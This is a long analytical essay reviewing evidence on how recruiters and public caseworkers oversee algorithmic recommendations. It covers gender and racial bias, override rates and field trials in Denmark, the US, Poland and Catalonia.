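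This result does ease a separate worry, which Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan, that a fair AI could help a biased manager discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is better by at least two points. If the woman would score seven and the man six, but the manager misjudges them as eight and five, he hires the woman. With a perfectly accurate AI, he sees that the gap is only one point and hires the man. The experiment found no sign of this effect, though it might be hard to detect among people who barely used the AI.

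Other research gives more support to the idea of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. In another study they cite, only people aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI, which suggests that some people follow biased advice because they don't recognise the bias.

### Algorithm aversion or guesswork

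Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low adherence as algorithm aversion. Participants did turn down advice that would have earned them more, which is algorithm aversion in one sense of the term. But there are good reasons to doubt that dislike of algorithms explains much of the low adherence.

The participants seem to have been close to guessing. Without AI, the HR professionals chose applicants who did no better than a random selection. Across both professions, the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. That measure tends to be low for either-or decisions, but it still suggests that people had little idea who would be good at sums. If nine choices in ten have nothing to do with the AI's grades, and the tenth always follows them, the higher-graded applicant will win 55% of the time. That pattern could come from aversion, inattention or people treating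 the exercise as a lottery.

Choices also shifted towards the AI's prejudices, which should not happen if people reject advice because it comes from a machine. It is more accurate to say that participants gave both AIs a little weight, enough to pick up some of the generic AI's bias but too little to benefit from its accuracy.

Following the generic AI would not obviously have been better, either. It would have produced more correct sums by marking people down for their gender and nationality, and an overseer who refuses that advice may be doing the job properly. To show aversion to AI, the study would have needed to give some participants the same grades from a human expert, as Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did.

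### Why the warning made no difference

The equal adherence shows that a plain warning, repeated in a check question and visible on the screen, didn't make professionals noticeably more wary. It does not prove that participants knowingly chose to discriminate, because people who pay little attention to any advice will follow good and bad advice at similar rates.

Afterwards, participants also rated the two AIs as equally fair, with HR professionals giving them about 3 out of 4 on average. Some may have forgotten the warning or not believed it, but their other answers suggest that some didn't see the problem. Asked whether it was acceptable in the experiment to choose someone by gender, HR professionals averaged just above "rarely" on a scale from "never" to "always". Asked whether they cared more about performance or about giving everyone a fair chance, their average answer was near the middle,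 slightly towards fairness.

Participants showed little open hostility. On average, they rated men and women, and Germans and Italians, as about equally honest, hard-working and reliable. An average can hide a few very prejudiced people, and others may have concealed their views. Still, the answers fit indifference and honest disagreement better than ill will. Some participants may have thought it fair to use gender if it helped to predict who could add.

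### Putting the company first

Thirteen of the participants later gave one-hour interviews, and seven of them joined workshops. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". Several interviewees said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". Another said they would decide according to company policy.

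These two speakers worked in banking, and an Italian HR professional described non-discrimination as more or less an obligation in recruitment. The report's tables are also inconsistent about whether nine or four of the 13 interviewees worked in HR. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some professionals see themselves as representing their employer, but weak evidence of how many recruiters do. They also can't fully explain the experiment's results, because its participants had no employer to please.

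The interviews also show that loyalty can come from uncertainty. Most interviewees didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI, although 71% of the experiment's participants said their company had a diversity policy. Interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Without such guidance, it is natural to fall back on what the company seems to want.

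Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from this that if staff adopt their organisation's norms, and those norms are biased, a review by the same organisation may approve the bias. This complicates Green's case for institutional oversight. A hospital that has always preferred nurses without career breaks might see nothing wrong with software that does the same.

### What adding numbers can say about hiring

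The experiment was very different from a recruiter's work. The "job" was five minutes of arithmetic, and a bad choice cost the participant less than a euro. Interviewees complained that there were no résumés. They also doubted that an AI could grade an interview, which many considered the most important part of a hiring decision. Real recruiters have more reason than the participants did to take good advice and to put the employer first.

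Participants were also users of the AI rather than appointed overseers. The researchers warned them about discrimination and told them they were free to disregard the grades, but the report does not mention any instruction to prevent unfairness. A recruiter whose employer had given her that duty might have behaved differently. The low adherence and the exact size of any shift in bias are therefore poor guides to how recruiters treat a ChatGPT summary. The finding that the warning failed is more likely to apply there, because Kupfer and colleagues also found that a warning did not improve people's choices.

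### Rewards and the feeling of responsibility

There seems to be no published experiment in which some recruiters are paid for speed and others for fair or accurate decisions. The case for changing recruiters' targets therefore rests on examples from other fields, such as Robodebt, and on general research about work. Sterz and colleagues draw on a standard model in which people are more motivated by jobs that offer variety, a complete task, clear importance, autonomy and feedback. Reviewing software scores for hours offers little of this, and recruiters rarely find out whether they were right.

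Employers can still take some inexpensive steps. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that someone review overrides for signs of bias, which would help expose ill will. If the software recommends women and men equally but a recruiter's overrides mostly remove women, the review will reveal the pattern even if each decision has a plausible reason. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend training recruiters on when to override and on their legal responsibility for discriminatory outcomes. They also want employers to re-evaluate past candidates when they discover a bias. Re-evaluation would give indifferent recruiters a practical reason to care, because an error they ignored could create extra work for them later.

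Decision support can also make people feel less responsible for an outcome. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. Those researchers compared this to obeying an authority, where responsibility seems to pass to whoever gives the order. A recruiter who would be ashamed to reject the nurse for her career break may feel no shame when the software rejects her and the recruiter confirms the list.

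In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. A second action was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, so a recruiter probably needs a real alternative, but not unlimited freedom, to feel that a decision is hers. A screen with only a button to confirm the ranking would be the worst design.

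Participants in all the groups also held the AI responsible, about as much as its developer. Faas and colleagues warn that people who think of an AI as a moral agent may assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. A recruiter who believes the software already accounts for fairness has less reason to look for unfairness herself, even if she cares about it.

Kupfer and colleagues' experiment showed, however, that making recruiters feel more responsible is not enough. A recruiter who feels responsible for the nurse also needs to know that her manager will accept the two-day delay.

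## Oversight on a working recruitment platform in Denmark

Most of the evidence on recruiters' attention and aims comes from experiments with invented vacancies and small rewards. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers, instead analyses recruiters' ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. It uses records of 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 to compare how evenly recruiters, software and a combination of the two selected women and men. Of the two authors, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data.

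### How the recruiters worked

A Jobindex recruiter takes a job from a queue, searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contacts them about the job. Jobindex tells recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per job, and they contacted 23 on average. They saw search summaries of about 106 CVs for each job and opened about 24.

Since 2023, software has shown the recruiter a list of 100 recommended candidates before she starts searching. The software compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV and predicts how well they match. Jobindex trained it on the replies of people whom recruiters had contacted earlier. The recruiter can check the list and then add people through her own searches, or skip the list and only search. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

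The search results show experience, education and skills but hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender. In September 2021, Jobindex removed names and photos from the results and stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender, so that recruiters would not take these into account. To measure gender balance, Kaya and Bogers used the gender that earlier job seekers had given and inferred the rest from first names. The inferences were about 99% accurate in tests, but roughly 23% of CVs remained unclassified. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers used only self-reported gender.

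### The parity ratio and the 80% rule

The parity ratio is women's selection rate divided by men's:

parity ratio = (women selected ÷ women available) ÷ (men selected ÷ men available)

If recruiters contact eight of every 10,000 women and ten of every 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a lower ratio means men had a better chance. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for each month and averaged the 27 results. In the main analysis, they counted everyone whose CV was online that month as "available".

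The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, sets a threshold ratio of 0.8 and comes from US guidelines on employee selection. Kaya and Bogers use it only for illustration because it may not suit Europe. Its future in the United States is also doubtful. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio would still be a useful measurement without the rule, because tools just above and below the threshold, such as those scoring 0.81 and 0.79, differ little.

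### Whom the software and the recruiters selected

Kaya and Bogers estimated what the software would do alone by taking its "top picks" for each job. If the recruiter contacted ten people for a job, the top picks were the first ten people on the software's list.

| Selection | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |
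| People contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, people contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people found in later searches | 0.876 |

If the database held equal numbers of women and men, which is roughly true of the CVs with a known gender, the software would pick about 9.5 women for every 23 people. Recruiters who skipped the list would contact 10.3, and those who checked it 10.6. Both groups would therefore contact about one more woman per job than the software would pick. Recruiters who checked the list would contact only about one more woman for every three or four jobs than those who skipped it.

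The best evidence that recruiters improved on the software comes from jobs where they checked the list. In those jobs, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted from the same lists had a ratio of 0.791. Differences between jobs cannot explain this gap. The order of the list may explain a little of it, because the software's higher-ranked candidates were more balanced than its full list of 100. The ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people contacted in these jobs came from the list, so recruiters who took a few names from the very top could have contacted a somewhat more balanced group without any further judgement.

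The ratio also rose as recruiters narrowed their selection. When they skipped the list, it was 0.687 among the people whose summaries they saw, 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. That is plausible, but recruiters could contact someone without opening the CV, so the people they contacted were not always those they had examined most closely.

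### Whether the workflow meets the four conditions

Kaya and Bogers describe this workflow as "in line with the necessary preconditions for effective human oversight" identified by Sterz and colleagues. Their reason is that recruiters are responsible for the final selection and take part in the whole process. This is a good argument that recruiters have causal power, but it is little evidence that the other conditions are met.

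Recruiters at Jobindex have unusually strong causal power. They can ignore the list, reject anyone on it and search the rest of the database. If the software leaves out an experienced nurse because of a career break, a recruiter can still find her by searching for ward experience. But the recruiters' power ends with the invitation, because the employer decides whom to hire. The paper doesn't mention any way for recruiters to correct the software, which Jobindex did not retrain during the 27 months.

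Recruiters can read the job advertisement and the candidate's professional history, which should often be enough to recognise a poor match. They also see how many people reply positively, but rarely learn whom the employer hires. The screen does not show how many women the software has recommended.

Kaya and Bogers did not measure self-control. In busy periods, Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job, and the researchers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month. If they are right, workload affected how fairly recruiters chose. But recruiters who found about three-quarters of their candidates through their own searches were not just approving the software's list.

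The evidence on intentions is weakest. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity "consciously or subconsciously", but they did not ask the recruiters, and an unconscious tendency is not an intention to reduce a risk. Jobindex can judge recruiters by candidates' replies, which could discourage them from looking further for women. But there was little sign that balance and positive replies conflicted. The correlation between a job's parity ratio and its share of positive replies was 0.067, so more balanced selections did very slightly better. A positive reply shows only that the candidate liked the job, not that the employer wanted the candidate.

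If the four conditions differed greatly between recruiters, some recruiters should have made consistently fairer selections than others, but differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation. They may all have worked under similar conditions, but a single job is also a very noisy measure. With 23 contacts and an expected 10.6 women, chance will often produce anything from eight to 13, so the small percentage doesn't show that the individual recruiter is unimportant.

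### Reducing an imbalance that recruiters could not see

Recruiters chose more evenly between men and women than the software did, even though the search results hid candidates' gender. They may have guessed it from other details, such as membership of a women's professional network. Kaya and Bogers also do not make clear whether a CV showed the candidate's name once opened, although Jobindex was trying to keep gender out of recruiters' decisions.

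Another explanation is that recruiters reduced the imbalance by correcting the software's other mistakes. Suppose the software gives too little weight to part-time experience, and more women than men in the database have worked part-time. A recruiter who values that experience more will contact more women than the software would have, even without thinking about gender. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the software had learned some of its bias from recruiters' choices when they could still see names and photos.

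On this explanation, the recruiters could tell when the software had misjudged a person, but not that it was recommending too few women. Epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues define it, includes knowing about the risk one is supposed to reduce. A recruiter at Jobindex could therefore meet the condition for individual errors but fail it for gender imbalance, and still reduce the imbalance as a side effect.

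A side effect like this is unreliable because it works only where the imbalance comes from mistakes that recruiters can recognise, and they would not notice if it stopped working. For example, if a software update lowered the ratio of the recommended candidates from 0.7 to 0.5, a recruiter would still see 100 professional histories.

Showing recruiters each candidate's gender would be a risky remedy, because they could also use it to discriminate. In the European Commission's experiment, German participants who could see nationality favoured Germans even when their AI ignored nationality. It would be safer for someone else to calculate the ratio and report it to a person with authority over the software. Kaya's analysis shows this is feasible, since Jobindex had the names needed to measure the imbalance but hid them from its recruiters.

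### Whether checking the list made recruiters fairer

Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining people and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". They base this mainly on the ratio of 0.876 among people whom recruiters found after checking the list, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who skipped it. They suggest that looking at the list influenced or inspired the recruiters' later searches.

However, recruiters decided for each job whether to check the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in, so jobs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A balanced selection may have been easier to find for the jobs they chose to check, even without the check.

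The software's own results suggest that this happened. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in checked jobs and 0.699 in all jobs, so the ratio in skipped jobs must have been lower. If x is that ratio, and each group counts in proportion to its number of jobs, then:

37,070 × 0.710 + 21,695 × x = 58,765 × 0.699, which gives x ≈ 0.680

The same calculation works for the full list of 100. The figures for skipped jobs are approximate because Kaya and Bogers averaged over months rather than jobs.

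| | Skipped jobs | Checked jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's full list | about 0.613 | 0.659 | about 0.046 |
| Software's top picks | about 0.680 | 0.710 | about 0.030 |
| People contacted by recruiters | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.041 |

Looking at a list cannot change what the software put on it, so the differences in the first two rows must come from the jobs. They are about as large as the difference between the recruiters' results. Recruiters who checked the list and those who never looked at it each had a ratio about 1.2 times that of the software's top picks, so both groups improved on the software by about the same proportion. Checking might still have had some effect, since the mix of jobs could affect recruiters and software differently, but these data give little reason to think so.

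The high ratio of 0.876 could also arise without any inspiration. Suppose 11 men and nine women in the database are suitable for a job, and a recruiter who searches alone contacts all 20. If the database has equal numbers of men and women, her ratio is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. Now suppose she first contacts six of the men and four of the women from a list, then searches and finds the other five men and five women. Her ratio for the later search is 1, although she has contacted the same 20 people. The ratio is higher because the list contained a larger share of the suitable men than of the suitable women.

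The mix of jobs is especially important because Kaya and Bogers compared the people selected with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they were qualified. Suppose the database has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, including 19 female and 81 male electricians. A recruiter who ignores gender and contacts 20 electricians will contact about four women and 16 men, a ratio of 0.25. The low figure would reflect who becomes an electrician rather than how the recruiter chose. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs like this, their ratio would be lower for reasons unrelated to the list.

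The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the people contacted with others in the same job category. Men still had a better chance than women in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, even though women made up 70.5% of the nursing and midwifery CVs. Some real bias therefore seems likely, although people in one category can differ greatly in experience. This analysis did not separate checked jobs from skipped ones, so it cannot show whether the list helped.

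Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been overcompensating for the known gender imbalance in some occupations. That could explain why men did well in nursing, but women should then also have done well in male-dominated fields. Instead, men had the better chance in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories.

The paper's explanation of change over time has a similar problem. The ratio for checked jobs rose during the study, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to recruiters learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the software's recommendations for those jobs also became more balanced, without any retraining, so a change in the jobs or in the CV database could have caused both improvements.

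The text of the paper also overstates the main difference, giving the gap between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063 instead of 0.041. This is probably a copying error, because 0.063 is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813. The paper reports different significance levels for the two comparisons, which suggests that the researchers tested them separately and that the error affects only the printed figure.

Jobindex could settle whether a biased list makes recruiters fairer by hiding the list for a random selection of jobs and comparing the results with those of the other jobs. Until someone does that, the study is poor evidence for such an effect, though it is good evidence that recruiters can reduce the bias in a list they are given.

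### Trials of AI interviews in real hiring

Some employers have run randomised trials, though mostly of AI that gathers information rather than AI that recommends people. The largest, by Jabarian and Henkel, tested AI voice interviewers for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Recruiters offered jobs to 8.70% of the applicants interviewed by people and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI.

The additional offers do not seem to have gone to worse applicants. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of those hired. This may be because the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to the decision.

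Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of surveyed recruiters predicted, before learning the results, that AI interviews would be of lower quality. If each recruiter had been free to refuse the AI interviews, many might have rejected useful information.

The recruiters also used the two kinds of interview differently. They scored AI interviews higher, mainly by giving fewer low marks, but relied less on the interview score and more on a separate language test. Relying less on the score could be sensible caution about a conversation they had not taken part in, or mild algorithm aversion. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure what would have happened if recruiters had given the AI interviews more weight.

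The higher offer rate may also be partly due to separating the interviewer from the judge, rather than to the AI. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, whereas every AI interview went to a recruiter who had not been involved. To test this explanation, the company would have to let recruiters judge interviews conducted by their colleagues. This possibility matters for oversight because a recruiter who did not conduct the interview may find it easier to assess the answers independently.

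Independent review takes time, however. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. That is understandable, since they had already heard the interviews they conducted themselves, but an employer that counts only the interviewing time saved may leave recruiters too little time for review.

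In the trials by Aka and colleagues, recruiters who saw reports from AI interviews chose stronger finalists. Two of the researchers worked for the platform that supplied the interviews. Each report had a link to the full transcript and video, but recruiters typically did not use such links. They could disregard the AI's skill ratings but had little evidence to challenge them.

Those ratings appear to have been accurate. An independent software developer read 60 of the transcripts and judged whether each candidate had shown any proficiency in three skills. The developer agreed with the AI in 96.1% of the 180 judgements. The better shortlists therefore probably resulted from good information rather than good oversight. If the ratings had been wrong, recruiters who did not open the transcripts would have had trouble noticing.

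### When AI advice makes selection more even

AI advice can reduce bias when the people who receive it are more biased than the software. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), found that evaluators without AI scores rated women lower than men, and that showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. The researchers estimate that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before using it reduced gender diversity.

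At Jobindex, the software was more biased than the recruiters, and they improved its selections. These results are compatible, but an employer cannot know which case applies to it unless it measures how its recruiters choose without AI advice. That comparison becomes much harder once the software is in regular use.

Balancing a list by gender does not guarantee an unbiased choice. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which balancing the lists people chose from reduced bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people strongly preferred one gender.

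Applicants' choices can also affect who benefits. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, some applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. Those who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a person. Later research with the same company found that offering this choice helped the firm and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

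## Officials and caseworkers who use similar systems

Officials who respond to reports of child abuse, help jobseekers or decide when prisoners may leave jail use scores much like those recruiters use. Several public agencies have let researchers study how their staff used the scores, which provides some evidence that recruiters aren't unusual. Some officials have almost never overruled a tool, while others have set aside a third of a tool's strongest recommendations.

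### How to read an override rate

Suppose three officials each review 1,000 recommendations and override 60 of them, an override rate of 6%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert official | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Good system, prejudiced official | 50 | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| Poor system, passive official | 300 | 45 | 15 | 270 |

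The override rate gives only the total of correct and mistaken overrides, so it can't tell these officials apart.

The American judges in Green's review who frequently overrode release recommendations also often treated Black defendants more harshly, so a high override rate may not be a sign of vigilance.

Staff can correct a system's error only by overriding it, so the override rate limits how many errors they can correct. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 1%, at least 90% of its errors go uncorrected. But this calculation requires the system's error rate, which must come from another source.

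### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Green acknowledged one case as a success for human oversight, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped by using county records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

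Staff investigated 66% of the cases with this label, so they overrode it in about a third. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used a technical fault to study whether staff overrode it in the right cases. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a miscalculated score. The researchers recalculated the scores for decisions made up to December 2017.

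Staff investigated 57% of the cases that were wrongly given the mandatory label, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels, only a little more than the 34% they overrode among all labels. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

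"Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. A child with a mistaken label could still have been in danger, so some of the 57% may have been good decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made the corrections possible, but they suggest several likely reasons. Workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records themselves, where the correct facts still appeared. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to contradict it. In terms of the four conditions, they had causal power and good epistemic access to each case, and their decisions suggest that they used both.

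The county's call screeners knew much less about the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which they had received minimal information about how it worked, found it unreliable and tried to learn more by guessing. Workers could compensate for a wrong score by judging the family on the evidence, without realising that the software had a fault. Someone else had to find the fault, as with the gender imbalance at Jobindex.

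### Whether the overrides in Allegheny helped

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk. The table shows the percentage of children investigated, leaving out cases in which staff had no choice.

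| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to more children being investigated overall, which partly explains the larger gap. But the relative difference was also larger. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when staff used it. The gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so staff are better described as preventing a wider gap than as narrowing an existing one.

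It is much less clear whether staff made more accurate decisions than the tool would have. In the researchers' first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. The result reversed after the county supplied a corrected dataset, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

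Better data would not fully solve this problem, because the decisions affect the outcomes used to judge them. A child is less likely to enter care if nobody investigates, which can make a decision not to investigate look right. Staff also had aims other than predicting what the tool predicts. Employers would face similar problems if they judged overrides only by what happened to the people they hired.

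### Two counties in Colorado

Two counties in Colorado have used similar tools, both from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand. Each tool scores a child's risk of entering care within two years, again from 1 to 20, and a team of caseworkers makes the decision. Neither tool uses the details of the new report, so the caseworkers always have relevant information that the score omits.

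In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see the scores. Those teams were told to discuss each case and reach an initial view before looking.

The researchers detected no association between scores and decisions, and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. When a score matched their view, caseworkers accepted it without question. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one called "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they looked for faults in the tool rather than reconsidering the case.

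Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. One team decided not to investigate a family despite a score of 19, because the agency had already looked into the past problems behind it. Others were guesswork. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They had all received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

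These caseworkers had causal power and judged for themselves, but they didn't know enough about the tool to judge when to take it seriously. Judging before they saw the score protected them from anchoring on it, but they seem to have anchored on their own first view instead. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so the transcripts do not show whether disregarding the scores did any harm. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and staff may have used it differently later.

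The best evidence on outcomes comes from the other county, one of Colorado's largest. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five people could see the score for roughly half of households, chosen at random. They typically looked at it after hearing the full report, then talked until they all agreed on a decision.

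Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the measure's components in advance but not how to combine them. Hospital visits are also an imperfect sign of maltreatment, since many injuries are accidents.

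The teams investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families by combining the score with other information. Their notes suggest that the score led them to look at things the tool could not assess, such as a recent change in a family with a long history of reports. The gains were mostly in the more complex cases.

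An override rate would not have shown any of this. The tool gave a score rather than a recommendation, so there was nothing definite to override, and an auditor who counted how many high-scoring families the teams left alone might have concluded that the teams were ignoring the tool. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it in the trial, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool alone decide for a group of children.

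The two counties differ in when teams see the score, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that teams should see it during their discussion rather than after. Nobody has tested the timing by itself, though an employer could do so fairly easily.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

The Polish employment offices that the EDPS criticised are the clearest case of passive oversight. From 2014 to 2019, an adviser interviewed each jobseeker and entered standard answers into a questionnaire. The software added up points and suggested one of three profiles. The third profile gave access to very little help, and about one in three jobseekers were in it, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The adviser had to enter a reason to change a profile.

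According to labour ministry figures for the first six months, reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), advisers accepted 99.4% of the profiles. Just over half of the advisers never changed a profile, and in about a third of the offices nobody did.

The system was too flawed for its quality to explain such a low override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained the scoring rules after a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to them in court. They found that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their existing assumptions. Nobody knows how many people the tool put in the wrong profile, but if it misplaced only 5%, overrides in 0.6% of cases could have corrected at most about one error in eight.

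Overrides probably became more common later. In 2019, the researchers surveyed one randomly chosen adviser in each of 190 offices. They asked what advisers did when a profile seemed wrong to them, which is more useful to know than how often advisers changed profiles.

| When a profile seemed wrong | Share of advisers |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Usually corrected it | 40% |
| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
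| Usually left it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

A third of advisers said they usually or always left a profile in place when they believed it was wrong. They lacked the practical power or the motivation to act, rather than the ability to spot errors. The true share may be higher, since people tend to describe their own work favourably.

Official figures can also miss overrides. In Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), some advisers describe choosing answers to make a person's real situation fit the questionnaire. One made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. If an adviser does this by choosing the answers, her override is recorded as agreement with the software. This discretion did not necessarily help jobseekers, since the third profile offered them the least.

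The same research helps explain the failures. Besides being overworked, advisers often held the interviews in shared offices, where the lack of privacy made it hard to concentrate. Offices that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told staff to "pick raisins", meaning to give training to people who were already likely to find a job. The advisers' self-control and fitting intentions were therefore weak, for reasons that had little to do with their characters. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has paid too much attention to individuals' mental limitations and too little to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

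Overriding took extra effort in both Poland and Allegheny County, where workers needed a supervisor's approval. Yet Allegheny's workers rejected a third of the mandatory labels. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Poland's covers every jobseeker and Allegheny's covers only the highest-scoring families. But the contrast suggests that a small obstacle alone does not stop staff from overriding if they have enough time and independent information.

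### Risk ratings in Catalan prisons

The RisCanvi software rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, be violent in prison, harm themselves or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter risk factors, which the software uses to calculate a low, medium or high rating. Officials called validators accept or change the rating, which then informs decisions on leave, transfers and early release. An audit by the consultancy Eticas found that the tool affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to Euronews (2024).

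A justice official estimates in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that validators agree with the software in at least 95% of cases. There seems to be no published count to confirm this. Some agreement is to be expected, because the software's rating depends on what the validators' own colleagues entered.

The only performance figures that AlgorithmWatch could find came from an official 2014 report. RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. If 110 of 1,000 prisoners reoffended, the tool would give a medium or high rating to about 85 of them and to about 383 of the other 890. Only 18% of the prisoners rated medium or high would therefore reoffend, which matches an outside researcher's analysis of the same data.

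If validators change 5% of the ratings, they change 50. Even if they use every change to lower the rating of someone who would not reoffend, at least 333 such people keep a higher rating. So 95% agreement is no evidence that the ratings are right about individuals. These cases do not prove that the validators are careless, since prisoners with a higher rating in this example are almost four times as likely to reoffend as those with a low one, and no validator could reliably pick out the 333 in advance.

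The software has changed since 2014. The Catalan government told the newspaper Ara that an external audit in 2023 found that the software's predictions were about as good as those of similar tools abroad. None of this evidence shows whether the validators' changes improve on the software. The validators have formal authority and detailed information about each prisoner, but their attention and aims are unknown.

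In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals rejected fully automated risk assessment but valued software for double-checking difficult cases. Like recruiters, however, they may not use software the way they say they do.

### How hiring differs

The most obvious difference is the volume of cases. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. A recruiter who spent that long on each of 400 applications would need 80 hours. The Colorado teams also discussed reports with low scores, and Allegheny's workers investigated about 30% of the cases that the tool placed at the very bottom. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranking cannot do the same. Public agencies can be overloaded too, as in Poland, so the lesson for employers is to limit the number of cases each person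 handles.

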